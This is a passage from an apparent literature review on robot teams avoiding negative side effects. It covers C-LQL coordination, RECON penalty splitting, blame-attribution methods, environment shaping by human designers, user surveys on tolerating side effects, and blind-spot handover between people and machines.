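Existing planners for side effects in teams use the independent models. Choudhury and colleagues and Rustagi and Saisubramanian both start from a Dec-MDP in which the agents' transitions and task rewards are independent. They add a joint penalty for side effects as a lower-priority objective, and only this penalty links the agents. In Choudhury and colleagues' algorithm, C-LQL, neighbouring agents coordinate their choices. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's algorithm, RECON, divides the penalty among the agents so that each can plan alone.

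Their assumptions exclude the mover and the cleaner. Both groups assume that an agent acting alone causes no side effects, or negligible ones, but the mover dirties the rug by itself. Choudhury and colleagues also assume that side effects follow immediately from what the agents do together in a state, so the penalty can depend on what the cleaner does as the mover crosses the rug, but not on the cleaning four steps later.

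The third assumption is transition independence, and it matters most in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's model. They calculate the penalty from "dynamic global features", properties of the environment that agents can change, such as the sizes and locations of the shelves they carry. A dirty rug could be one of these features. The team would then incur a penalty at each step until the cleaner vacuumed the rug, which is what a planner needs in order to value cleaning. However, a feature that the mover sets and the cleaner resets violates transition independence, so the transition model cannot represent the repair even though the penalty could reward it.

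Neither method computes a joint policy in which one robot reverses another's side effect, so neither answers the 2020 survey's question about reversal. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) outlines future work on priorities that change over time and that agents can only partly observe, and on conflicts between agents that follow different priorities, but not on repair by a teammate. A planner that included such repair would have to give up transition independence, at least where the robots share something to repair, as event-driven models do, or rely on enough communication to plan centrally.

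## Simulated and robot teams that learn to reduce joint side effects

Robots using Choudhury and colleagues' C-LQL exchange messages at every step to deal with the joint penalty, whereas Rustagi and Saisubramanian's RECON uses a central program to split the penalty among the robots before they start. Both groups tested their methods mainly in small simulated worlds, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran a trial with two real robots.

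### Robots that are noisy together

Choudhury and colleagues describe a warehouse in which each robot pushes a box around its own room. Parts of each floor are noisy. One robot pushing a box over a noisy patch makes a negligible sound, but robots in adjacent rooms make a loud sound if they do this at the same time. Each robot can finish its own job without considering the others, so its model of the task leaves out the noise.

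They assume that the harm is never catastrophic and that only a small group of robots causes each instance of it. The small groups keep the problem manageable. An interaction graph has one node for each robot and a link for each group that can cause a side effect together. The joint penalty is then a sum over the groups:

$$R_N(s,a) = \sum_{l} R_l(s_l,a_l)$$

Here $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of the robots in group $l$. With four rooms in a row, the groups are robots 1 and 2, robots 2 and 3, and robots 3 and 4. If each robot can be in any of 25 squares, may or may not be pushing a box, and can move in four directions, it has 200 combinations of state and action. The tables for the three pairs need 120,000 entries in total, while one table for the whole team would need 1.6 billion.

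The designer has to supply this graph, which is easy when walls separate the robots and harder when they roam. Choudhury and colleagues leave it to future research to handle groups that form and dissolve while the robots work.

### Learning the penalty from approval

The robots don't know the joint penalty at first. They train in a simulator, which learns the penalty from a person who approves or disapproves of joint actions in particular joint states. Approved actions get a penalty of zero, and disapproved ones get a fixed penalty, which is 10 for noise in the box-pushing tests. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicts the penalty for combinations of joint state and action that the person never saw.

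The simulator can pick the combinations at random. This covers the possibilities evenly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of robots. The simulator can instead show the person whole runs in which the robots mostly follow their best task policies and occasionally make a random move. These runs concentrate on situations the robots actually reach, but neighbouring moments are similar, so each judgment adds less information.

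With five box-pushing robots, random questions worked better as more were asked, and the results came close to those with perfect knowledge of the penalty. Results from whole runs fluctuated regardless of the number of questions. Choudhury and colleagues explain that these runs follow the robots' original policies, so they give little information about the other joint actions, which the robots must take to avoid the noise. In a second test, with painting robots, random questions did better at first, but both methods halved the side effects when more questions were asked.

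They assume that every answer is correct. Real approvers make mistakes, and the tests do not show how quickly those mistakes worsen the results.

### Choosing actions together

C-LQL stands for coordinated lexicographic Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect from each action in each state. The method works as follows:

1. Each robot learns these values for its own task, ignoring the other robots.
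2. Each robot discards the actions that would lose more task value than its slack allows, using the same per-step rule as the single-agent lexicographic planner.
3. Neighbouring robots send each other lists of their remaining actions.
4. Together they choose the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected joint penalty, counting later penalties as well as the immediate one.
5. The robots act and update their values. In each group, one robot stores and updates the table of joint penalties.

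Step 4 is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each robot controls one variable, its next action, and each group has a cost that depends on its members' actions. The team looks for the combination of actions with the lowest total cost, although no single robot holds all the cost tables. Choudhury and colleagues solve it with Max-Sum, an existing algorithm they chose because it needs less communication than exact methods.

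Max-Sum works by passing messages along the links of the graph. Suppose three robots in a row have all reached noisy patches, and each can push or wait. The penalty is 10 for each adjacent pair that pushes at the same time. Robot 1's slack rules out waiting, so it has to push. Robot 2 receives messages giving the lowest penalty that each pair can achieve for each of its own actions:

| Robot 2's action | Pair with robot 1 | Pair with robot 3 | Total |
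|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 10, because robot 1 must push | 0, if robot 3 waits | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robot 2 waits, so robot 3 can push without penalty. If robot 3 had waited instead, robots 1 and 2 would still have made noise. In a longer row, each message also includes the best result that the robots further along can achieve. Max-Sum is guaranteed to find the best combination when the graph has no loops, as in these experiments, but not in general.

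The robots never share models of their tasks, which Choudhury and colleagues consider a privacy benefit. But even after training, the robots must observe their neighbours' states and exchange messages before every step. The method therefore needs a reliable connection between neighbours for as long as the team works.

### Results with boxes and paint

Choudhury and colleagues compared C-LQL with two methods in which the robots do not coordinate. In the equal-split method, each robot in a group takes an equal share of the joint penalty and learns alone. In the other, an all-knowing source gives each robot its own penalty. Such individual penalties would be hard to obtain in practice because the harm comes from the robots' interaction.

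The first experiment varied the slack for six box-pushing robots. C-LQL removed about 60% of the side effects while the robots kept at least 90% of their task value. The equal split removed about 50% and used more slack.

The robots work beside people, each painting its own area. If two or more enter a narrow corridor at once, the penalty is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. With five robots, C-LQL tended to beat the equal split only when the permitted slack was above 40% of the task value. In practice the robots used less than 5%, probably because of the strict per-step rule for using slack.

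Because the robots used so little of their slack, the next experiment allowed them 100% slack. The table shows the average share of slack that the box-pushing robots used.

| Robots | Squares per robot | C-LQL | Equal split | Individual penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 25 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 25 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 49 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

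C-LQL reduced side effects more than the other two methods for every team size. Its best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots, but those robots used an average of 35.9% of their slack, with individual robots using 28% to 45%. The conclusion that C-LQL works "without using much slack" fits the teams of four to six much better. The seven robots also had larger rooms, so the experiment can't separate the effects of team size and room size.

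Coordination also spread the burden more evenly. With four robots and an equal split of the penalty, one robot used 21.6% of its slack and the others less than 4%, whereas no robot used more than 7.1% with C-LQL. An equal split penalizes both robots for a noisy moment even if only one had an easy alternative, and neither robot learns which of them should change.

A team may be able to avoid a side effect that one robot cannot. For example, two robots may both have to cross noisy patches to reach their goals, but they can take turns. The single-agent algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient slack doesn't account for this coordination. Choudhury and colleagues found no simple replacement for teams, so they tested a range of slacks.

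All these results come from grids of 25 or 49 squares per robot. Each result is averaged over five randomly generated layouts, with five planning runs on each. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that distributed constraint optimisation can become intractable on large problems, and they designed RECON to avoid coordination while the robots work.

### Splitting one penalty into many

RECON is short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented it at a 2025 robotics conference, the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The method has four stages:

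1. Each robot computes its best policy for its own task. This is the naive policy.
2. A central monitor estimates the joint penalty that these policies produce when all the robots follow them at once.
3. If the penalty is above a tolerance, a second central component, the blame resolver, splits it into a penalty for each robot.
4. Each robot plans again alone, with its task as the higher priority and its own share of the penalty as the lower one.

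The monitor has to know the joint penalty already, from its designers or from human feedback. The robots receive only their own shares.

To divide the penalty, the resolver calculates how much lower it would be if one robot had behaved differently, so the result depends on which alternatives it compares. In the example of the blocked warehouse corridor, the penalty depends on how many robots carry large shelves. Comparing states where a robot carries the same shelf on different squares would not show the shelves' effect. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore vary only the features that robots can change and that determine the penalty, such as shelf size, and keep everything else fixed. The resulting states are the counterfactual neighbours of the current state. The resolver keeps only those that the team could have reached from its starting state, and for robot $i$ it uses the ones that differ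 in features robot $i$ controls.

Let $R_N(s)$ be the current joint penalty, $R_N^*$ the largest possible one, and $m_i$ the lowest penalty among robot $i$'s counterfactual neighbours. Each robot gets a score

$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - m_i\big)$$

and a share of the penalty in proportion to its score:

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

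Suppose two robots together cause a penalty of 6, and the maximum penalty is 10. Robot 1 could have lowered the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, while robot 2 could not have lowered it at all. Ignoring $\epsilon$, robot 1's score is (10 + 6 − 2)/2 = 7 and robot 2's is (10 + 6 − 6)/2 = 5. Robot 1 therefore gets 7/12 of the penalty, or 3.5, and robot 2 gets 5/12, or 2.5.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian want to give a smaller share of the penalty to robots that are already doing their best. Robot 2 does get a smaller share, but it is still penalized 2.5 for something it could not change. Every score lies between half the maximum penalty and the full maximum, so no robot's share is more than twice another's. In large teams, the shares become nearly equal. If there were 25 robots and only robot 1 could lower the penalty from 6 to 2, robot 1's share would be 0.33 and each of the others' would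 be 0.24, including any at the far end of the warehouse.

With a lexicographic ordering, the size of a robot's share of the penalty matters less than it would in a weighted sum, because halving all of a robot's penalties does not change which of its policies has the lowest penalty. Penalizing a harmless robot still matters, because the robot may use up its slack avoiding a place where its presence did no damage.

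Each robot's new penalty also depends only on its own state. A robot that shared a corridor with two others therefore learns that carrying a large shelf there is bad, even when the corridor is empty, and may take a longer route unnecessarily. Robots using C-LQL can check whether their neighbours are in the corridor, but they must communicate to do so.

The shares cover only situations that arose under the naive policies. If several robots leave one corridor and meet in another, they cause a side effect that the resolver never assessed. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict shares for new situations. One version uses the counterfactual neighbours as extra training data. Repeating the whole procedure after each change would take a lot of computation and wouldn't guarantee that every round improves the result.

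### Corals, kitchens and warehouses

RECON was tested in three simulated domains. In each, a robot received 100 points for finishing its task and lost 1 point per step. Its movements went wrong a fifth of the time.

| Domain | Task | Joint side effect | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater sampling | Collect chemical samples from the seabed | Several robots with chemical residue near a coral | 20 × 20 |
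| Kitchen | Cook soup or clean | Food and dishes close to smelly rubbish bins | 15 × 15 |
| Warehouse | Fetch shelves, have them processed and return them | Several robots with shelves in one narrow corridor | 15 × 15 |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian used 25 robots in each domain and let between 10% and 100% of them replan, starting with those that had the largest shares of blame. In the underwater and warehouse domains, the penalty levelled off once half the robots had replanned, while in the kitchen it kept falling steadily. They let half replan in the remaining experiments, arguing that changing every robot is impractical in a large system. The two versions with a prediction model had the lowest penalties in every domain. In these later tests, letting all the robots replan cut the penalties by more than a further 60% compared with letting half replan.

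For comparison, they adapted two existing methods, the considerate reward from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues and the difference reward. The difference reward normally penalizes a robot by how much the penalty would change if that robot were absent. The adapted version did well underwater but no better than the naive policies in the kitchen and warehouse.

The adaptation may explain much of that failure, because it subtracts the *highest* penalty among the robot's alternatives from the current one. Suppose the joint penalty is 6 when a robot has a large shelf, 5 when it has a small one and 2 when it has none. For the robot with the large shelf, RECON uses the drop of 4 from having no shelf, whereas the adapted difference reward assigns a penalty of 1. A robot with the small shelf gets a negative penalty, in effect a reward, because taking the large shelf would have been worse. The comparison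 is therefore weak evidence about difference rewards in their usual form.

The penalty grows logarithmically with the number of robots involved. For $N$ robots carrying a given kind of object, it is $\beta\log(\alpha N + 1)$, where $\beta$ sets how serious the harm is and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it builds up. This reflects the idea that an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor hardly makes things worse. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1, the penalty is 2.40 for ten robots and 2.48 for eleven.

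The same formula gives one robot a penalty of 0.69, and adding a second raises it by only 0.41. The first robot therefore adds the most to the penalty, which fits poorly with the assumption that robots are harmless or nearly harmless on their own. Because each additional robot adds less, no robot in a crowded corridor can lower the penalty much by changing its behavior alone, so the resolver has little basis for telling the robots apart.

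Rustagi and Saisubramanian also timed the methods with 10 to 100 robots, and run times grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The considerate reward was fastest because it plans for one robot and treats the others as part of the environment. RECON took longer than the difference reward because it evaluates more alternatives, and the versions with a prediction model took the longest. The computation happens before the robots start work, so a slow planner is less of a problem than it would be for C-LQL. The results support the claim that RECON scales with the number of robots, but they are weaker evidence that it scales to bigger buildings, since the grids had 225 or 400 squares and each domain had only five layouts.

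### Two robots on a real floor

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran RECON on two mobile robots that carried boxes of different sizes to their destinations in a mock warehouse, where certain places were marked as sensitive. They compared RECON with the naive policies and the two adapted methods, and report that it reduced side effects on the real robots too.

The trial shows that the computed policies can run on real machines. It was a less demanding test of joint side effects, because the penalty applied when either robot carried a box over a marked place. A single-agent method could therefore have taught each robot to avoid the marks. The trial also used only two robots, so it could not test RECON's main advantage, that it still works when the team is too large to plan for jointly.

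### Other ways to divide blame

RECON assigns a robot a share of the penalty even if the robot could not have helped reduce it. Difference rewards and Shapley values avoid this but have other problems. A robot's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is here the amount the penalty falls when that robot corrects its behaviour, averaged over every order in which the robots could correct theirs one at a time.

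The table applies the usual difference reward, the Shapley value and RECON to two robots in a corridor. The current penalty is 6 and the maximum is 10.

| Situation | Difference reward | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only both together block the corridor, so either could clear it | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Either one alone blocks it, so neither could clear it | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
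| Robot 1 could lower the penalty to 2, robot 2 has no influence | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 3.5 and 2.5 |

The difference reward penalizes the robots by twice the actual penalty in total when either could clear the corridor, but by nothing when both would have to leave, so in that second case neither has a reason to change. RECON's built-in minimum score is useful there because it penalizes both robots even though neither could have helped alone. The Shapley value gives sensible answers in all three cases, but computing it requires considering every subset of the team. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected it because there are about 34 million subsets of 25 robots and about $10^{30}$ of 100. In *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures*, Natan, Stern and Kalech apply approximate Shapley values to the faults that delay a team of moving robots.

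In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) ask what a good division of blame should look like. The loss they divide is the difference between the reward the team would earn under the best joint policy and the reward it earned.

The mover and cleaner from the previous section are an example. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the best plan was for the mover to cross the rug and the cleaner to vacuum it, at a total cost of 13.8. If the mover crosses but the cleaner doesn't vacuum, the cost is 16, a loss of 2.2. Changing only the mover's action, so that it goes round the rug, would reduce the cost to 15, a gain of 1. Changing only the cleaner's action, so that it vacuums, would reduce the cost to 13.8, a gain of 2.2.

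| Method | Mover's blame | Cleaner's blame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution (the gain if that agent alone changed) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Average participation | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Average participation is Triantafyllou and colleagues' own method. For each subset of agents, it divides the gain from all of them changing their behavior together equally among those who affect the result, then averages over the subsets. In this example, all three methods blame the cleaner more than the mover, although the mover dirtied the rug, because crossing the rug was part of the best plan and the cleaner failed to do its part.

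Marginal contribution assigns more total blame than the team's loss, and average participation assigns less. The Shapley value divides the loss exactly, but it can discourage an agent from improving. Suppose a cleaner can patrol the rug or stay in its dock. With the actual mover, which is careless, the team scores 4 if the cleaner stays and 5 if it patrols. With a perfect mover, the team would score 10 if the cleaner stayed and 7 if it patrolled. The cleaner's Shapley blame is the average of the points its choice loses with each mover. That is 0.5 if it stays and 1.5 if it patrols, so patrolling helps the real team but triples the cleaner's blame.

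Triantafyllou and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where one agent moved through an 8-by-8 grid containing penalty squares, and a second agent could override its moves by taking a penalty. The second agent planned with a model of the first agent's behavior, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. A blame method that encourages good performance should blame the second agent least when its model is accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value did not.

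They also proved that no method can have all four of the following properties:

- It distributes the whole loss.
- It gives equal blame to agents that contribute equally.
- It gives no blame to an agent that makes no difference to any group's result.
- It never gives an agent more blame for a policy that does at least as well for the team, when the others' policies stay the same.

A designer therefore has to choose which property to give up. In a second simulation, four agents had to coordinate, and the researchers varied how many had to change before the result improved. When two had to change together, marginal contribution assigned no blame. When any single agent could have fixed the problem, the total blame it assigned exceeded the loss. A designer who splits the penalty for a blocked corridor would face the same trade-off.

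*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also builds on the Shapley value. Its method guarantees that an agent's share of responsibility does not fall when the agent's influence on the outcome grows.

### Blaming a cleaner that caused nothing

No one has tested RECON on a team that includes a repairer, but its formula shows how it would divide the penalty. Suppose the mover leaves dirt with a penalty of 6, and the maximum is again 10. The cleaner did not make the dirt but could remove it, so its score is (10 + 6 − 0)/2 = 8. If the resolver counts only what each robot can still change, the mover's score is 5 because it has no vacuum. The resolver then assigns 3.7 of the penalty to the cleaner and 2.3 to the mover. If the resolver also counts the mover's ability to have kept the rug clean by going round it, both scores are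 8 and each robot receives 3. In both cases, the cleaner receives at least half the penalty.

This might help with planning, because a cleaner whose state includes the condition of the rug would then have an incentive to vacuum. But the result is wrong about who was at fault, and it could do harm if people used the shares of blame to decide which robot to reprogram or withdraw. RECON itself uses these shares to pick the robots that must replan, so it might select the cleaner and leave the mover's route unchanged.

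A similar problem arises in training teams of language-model agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) warns that when a team fails, using Shapley values to divide the result among the agents risks penalising attempts to fix errors along with the errors themselves. Its method looks for the earliest harmful message, blames the agent that sent it, and judges later messages separately, so an agent that tried to fix the problem can still receive credit.

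*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) also traces harm to its source. It gives each broken requirement a weight, multiplies that by 1 if the damage is irreversible or by 1/2 if it is reversible, and divides the result equally among the events responsible. It sets aside part of the blame when the origin is uncertain. If an agent reversibly breaks one of a task's four equally important requirements, the blame is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 before that deduction, and a later recovery doesn't reduce it.

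Under this rule, only the mover would be penalized for the dirt. It would still have a reason to go around the rug, but the penalty would give the cleaner no reason to vacuum, since the total stays the same whether or not the rug gets clean. A team that plans repairs may therefore need two measures, one that records who caused the damage and another, used for planning, that falls when somebody repairs it.

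### Robots with different jobs but no repair

The kitchen domain comes closest to a team with a complementary agent. One robot in five has a cleaning task, so a team of 25 has 5 cleaners and 20 cooks. But the cleaners empty rubbish as their assigned task and receive 100 points for finishing it. The side effect is that food and dishes come too close to the bins, which robots can avoid by keeping ingredients away or taking waste to a more distant bin. No cleaner restores food that a cook has spoiled, and the experiment does not compare teams with and without cleaners.

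These experiments also exclude repair because they assume transition independence. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest relaxing this assumption in future work and using robots' complementary skills to reduce side effects.

*Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026) drops the fixed rule that the task comes before side effects. For example, underwater robots near coral should prioritize protecting the reef over speed and saving energy, while robots in strong eddy currents should prioritize stability and saving energy over speed. The robots do not know at first which situation they are in, and one robot's measurements are not enough to tell, so several have to form a ring around a crevice and measure the water together.

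Their planner first sends groups of robots to the places that would rule out the most possible situations. Once only one possibility remains, a second algorithm finds routes that avoid collisions and follow the right order of priorities. The researchers report that both stages outperformed existing methods in three simulated domains, and they also ran the system on five mobile robots. This is a better example of robots needing each other than the noisy warehouse, where they mainly had to stay out of each other's way. However, the robots cooperate to find out what harm to avoid, and they still cannot repair harm that has already happened.

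## Studies with people as the complementary teammate

In a home, the teammate who can deal with the rug is usually a person. The owner knows that dirt on the rug matters, which the mover's model leaves out, and can roll the rug up, cover it or carry the box round it. Researchers have studied two ways for a person to prevent damage rather than clean up afterwards. The person can rearrange the surroundings so that the agent does less damage, or take over in situations that the agent handles badly.

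### Rearranging the room

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, propose that a designer, typically the user, make small changes to an agent's surroundings to reduce its side effects. The agent, which they call the actor, plans the best way to do its task without any information about side effects. The designer changes the environment but does not design the agent.

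They see several problems with teaching the actor about the rug instead. As described earlier, feedback teaches the actor little if its model leaves out the rug, and replanning can't help much if the whole floor is rug. Changing the model may also mean withdrawing the robot and testing it again, which is a lot of trouble to keep a rug clean. Companies already adapt their warehouses to robots. Amazon, for example, covered skylights to reduce glare and turned its air conditioning units to blow sideways, though it did this to make the robots work better, not to prevent side effects.

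The actor has an ordinary MDP. It shares two things with the designer: a description of the environment, such as a map, and some sample runs of its best policy. The designer's model has four parts:

- a finite set of allowed modifications $\Omega$, which includes changing nothing;
- a function $\Psi(E,\omega)$, which gives the new environment after modification $\omega$ to environment $E$;
- a cost $C(E,\omega)$ for each modification;
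- a penalty $N_\pi^E$ for the side effects of the actor's policy $\pi$ in environment $E$.

The designer ranks modifications by their utility, which is the reduction in penalty minus the cost:

$$U_\pi(\omega) = \big(N_\pi^E - N_\pi^{\Psi(E,\omega)}\big) - C(E,\omega)$$

This requires the cost and the penalty to be in the same units. There are also two tolerances. The actor's slack $\delta_A$ limits how much task performance it may lose in the rearranged room, and $\delta_D$ is the penalty that the designer will put up with. The search for a modification works as follows:

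1. The actor plans for the room as it is and shows the designer sample runs.
2. The designer infers the actor's policy from the runs and estimates the penalty. If it is within $\delta_D$, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the untried modification with the highest utility. If the best choice is to change nothing, the search ends.
4. The designer tries the modification on the original map, and the actor plans again. If the actor can't finish its task within its slack, the designer discards the modification.
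5. The search returns to step 2. When it ends, the designer keeps the room with the lowest penalty found.

The actor has to plan again for each trial, so the designer can limit how many modifications to test. When two would produce similar rooms, the designer drops the more expensive one.

Suppose the mover's route crosses 3 squares of a 12-square rug, with a penalty of 5 for each. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's simulations, covering the rug with a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square and removing it costs 0.4 per square. Either change avoids the total penalty of 15, so the sheet has a utility of 15 − 2.4 = 12.6 and removal has a utility of 15 − 4.8 = 10.2. The designer therefore lays the sheet, and the mover takes the same route at the same speed. If one sheet lasts for ten deliveries, its cost per delivery is 0.24.

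Moving the rug out of the way would also work for this route, but if the mover later took another route, it might cross the rug in its new place. A sheet protects the rug whatever the mover does. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call shaping robust when it keeps the damage within the designer's tolerance for every policy that the actor's slack allows.

### The guarantee for the agent's task

The procedure guarantees that the actor can still finish its task within its slack and that the side effects are no worse than in the original room, because the designer discards any room in which the actor fails and keeps the best of the rest. This guarantee depends on keeping the best room, but the algorithm as printed in 2021 returns the last room tried. Saisubramanian and colleagues corrected this in their 2022 journal version.

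The penalty may still exceed the designer's tolerance if no allowed modification both reduces it enough and is worth its cost. The proof assumes that the designer knows the actor's exact policy. A designer who has seen only a few runs may miss a route that the actor takes when it slips.

If a modification changes only features that the actor's policy doesn't depend on, the actor computes the same policy as before and needs no slack. For example, the mover's model treats rug as floor, which is why the mover damages the rug and also why covering the rug doesn't change its policy. Blocking off the rug, however, would force the mover to plan a new route.

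The actor never takes on extra work to save the designer work. Even if the route round the rug took only one extra step, the mover would cross the rug and the owner would have to lay a sheet. A planner that chose for the whole team might send the mover round. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe the arrangement as a game in which each side responds to the other's latest choice, so it isn't the joint policy that the 2020 survey called for.

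They extend the method to several similar actors, such as cars on a road with potholes, by adding up the reductions in penalty. They suggest lowering the speed limit where few cars pass and filling the potholes where many do, but their utility formula does not quite support this advice. In their experiments, lowering the limit costs 0.5 per pothole and filling costs 2, and either one stops cars from hitting potholes at speed. The formula leaves out the drivers' lost time, so the lower limit has the higher utility however many cars use the road, unless slowing down would take some car beyond its slack.

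### Simulated rooms and roads

In the box-pushing simulation, the designer could choose among 24 modifications to a room of 15 by 15 squares. The actor had no slack, and the designer tolerated no side effects. After watching at most five runs, the designer found a modification that removed the side effects without changing the actor's policy. The results were similar when every route to the goal caused damage.

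Testing at most three modifications worked about as well as testing as many as necessary. After 50 or 100 observed runs, the search with this limit tested three modifications, and the search without it tested six.

Shaping did better than feedback, in which a person approved or rejected up to 500 of the actor's actions. But the comparison put feedback at a disadvantage, because the actor had zero slack and so ignored any feedback that would have made its route slower. The actor's state also left out the rug.

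The driving simulation gave the car a slack of 25% because it could avoid a bumpy ride only by slowing down or taking a longer road. In the 2022 version, a designer who could test every modification removed all the side effects after seeing ten runs. With a budget of four modifications, the designer reduced the side effects but could not eliminate them.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also tested 10 to 300 cars at once. Feedback sometimes matched shaping when there were few cars, but it allowed 500 judgments per car, or 150,000 for 300 cars. Shaping substantially reduced side effects as the number of cars grew. The search for 300 cars took 752 seconds, or 491 with a budget of half the modifications.

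The designer in all these tests was a program with a model of the penalties and costs. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein left for later the question of whether people would choose the same modifications as the algorithm. In their experiments with people, they instead examined whether users would be willing to make such changes.

### What people say they would accept

They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and screened them for English and familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 people over 30, because earlier research had found them less likely to game surveys. After discarding responses that were incomplete or took less than a minute, they had 180 about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

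The robot sprayed water on the wall while it cleaned the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, or braked hard at stop signs. For the robot, the proposed change was a protective sheet over the surface. For the car, it was a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed.

| Answer | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% | 87.8% for bumps, 57.2% for hard braking |
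| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 (± 0.20) | 3.17 (± 0.17) |
| Trust unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may suffer if the side effects continue | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Would make the change | 74.5% | 92.5% |
| Would pay for it, among those willing | 64.4% (sheet, $10) | 62.0% (sensor, $50) |

Tolerance was 30 percentage points lower for hard braking than for a bumpy ride, so severity mattered. The answers about trust suggest that many people would give a system time to improve. Over a third of each group said they might trust the system less if nobody reduced its side effects over time.

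Fewer people are willing to make the change if they have to pay for it. Based on the last two rows of the table, about 48% of all respondents in the robot survey would both lay the sheet and buy it, and about 57% in the car survey would do the same with the sensor. Respondents were also answering about imagined machines, so agreeing to lay the sheet took no effort.

The 92.5% for the car is weaker evidence for environment shaping than it looks, because the sensor changes the car, not the road. In the simulation, road authorities filled potholes or lowered speed limits, whereas the respondents were only agreeing to fit an accessory. Only the sheet resembles a simulated modification.

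Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, reports on a survey of user attitudes that is also the subject of a 2021 paper by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein. Like the survey above, it screened 500 people, invited 300 and asked about the same side effects. It had 183 valid responses per domain instead of 180, but it is probably the same survey, so its agreement with the figures above doesn't count as a replication.

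It also reports that users were willing to help by giving feedback, marking out areas where the system can operate safely, or rearranging the surroundings. Saisubramanian describes feedback as the simplest of these. Users were also generally willing to accept worse task performance, such as a longer route, in exchange for fewer side effects. They were more positive about this trade-off for cars, because human drivers also take detours to avoid a bumpy road. This willingness supports the idea of slack, which the single-agent planners described earlier depend on, but the reported results don't include how much slack people would allow.

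The survey also did not measure whether side effects change what people do. Saisubramanian cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues for the concern that users may lose trust in a system and abandon it even when it outperforms people. Someone who says their trust is unaffected might still stop using a robot that sprays the wall every day for a month.

### Letting the better one act

Rearranging the room works when the person knows in advance where the trouble will be. Another approach is to predict, moment by moment, whether the person or the machine is more likely to make a serious mistake, and let the other one act. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for this. The paper defines a blind spot as a region of states where a person or machine makes systematic errors that have serious consequences in the real world.

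Their example is a car trained in a simulator that has trucks but no ambulances. The car can detect ambulances but has learned to ignore the features that distinguish them, because those features never mattered in training. A person recognises ambulances but may not be comfortable driving among large trucks. The researchers have simulator data and a limited set of the person's demonstrations on roads without trucks, but no real-world feedback that would reveal a mistake.

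The method first looks for features the machine has missed. It trains a model to predict the person's actions from everything the machine can sense, and notes which features the model uses. It then removes features one at a time as long as the predictions don't get worse. For example, this step keeps an ambulance detector but removes the colour of the trees.

The next step labels the recorded situations:

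- In the simulator, the method assumes that the machine's choice is the best one. If the action it predicts for the person would be much worse, it marks a blind spot for the person.
- In the demonstrations, if the two would act differently and a missed feature is present, such as an ambulance, it marks a blind spot for the machine.
- If they would act differently in a demonstration and no missed feature is present, it assumes that the person made a random error and marks the situation against the person.

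There is far more simulator data than demonstration data, so training on all of it would make the person look worse than they are. The method corrects for this by estimating how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world. Let $\alpha_h$ be the share of situations that are blind spots for the person, $\alpha_a$ the share for the machine, and $\alpha_n$ the share that either can handle. The simulator contains only the person's blind spots and safe situations, and the demonstrations contain only the machine's and safe ones. The shares observed in the two sets of data are then

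$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n}, \qquad\text{with}\quad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1$$

If half of the simulator situations are blind spots for the person and a third of the demonstrations are blind spots for the machine, the real shares are 40% for the person, 20% for the machine and 40% for neither. The calculation assumes there are no situations that both handle badly, such as an ambulance among trucks.

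The method resamples the data to match these shares and trains two models to predict the probability that a new situation is a blind spot for the machine ($p_a$) and for the person ($p_h$). The machine acts if $p_a \le p_h$, and otherwise the person does. This rule doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be, so the mover would act if it had a 30% chance of breaking a vase and the owner had a 40% chance of scuffing the wall.

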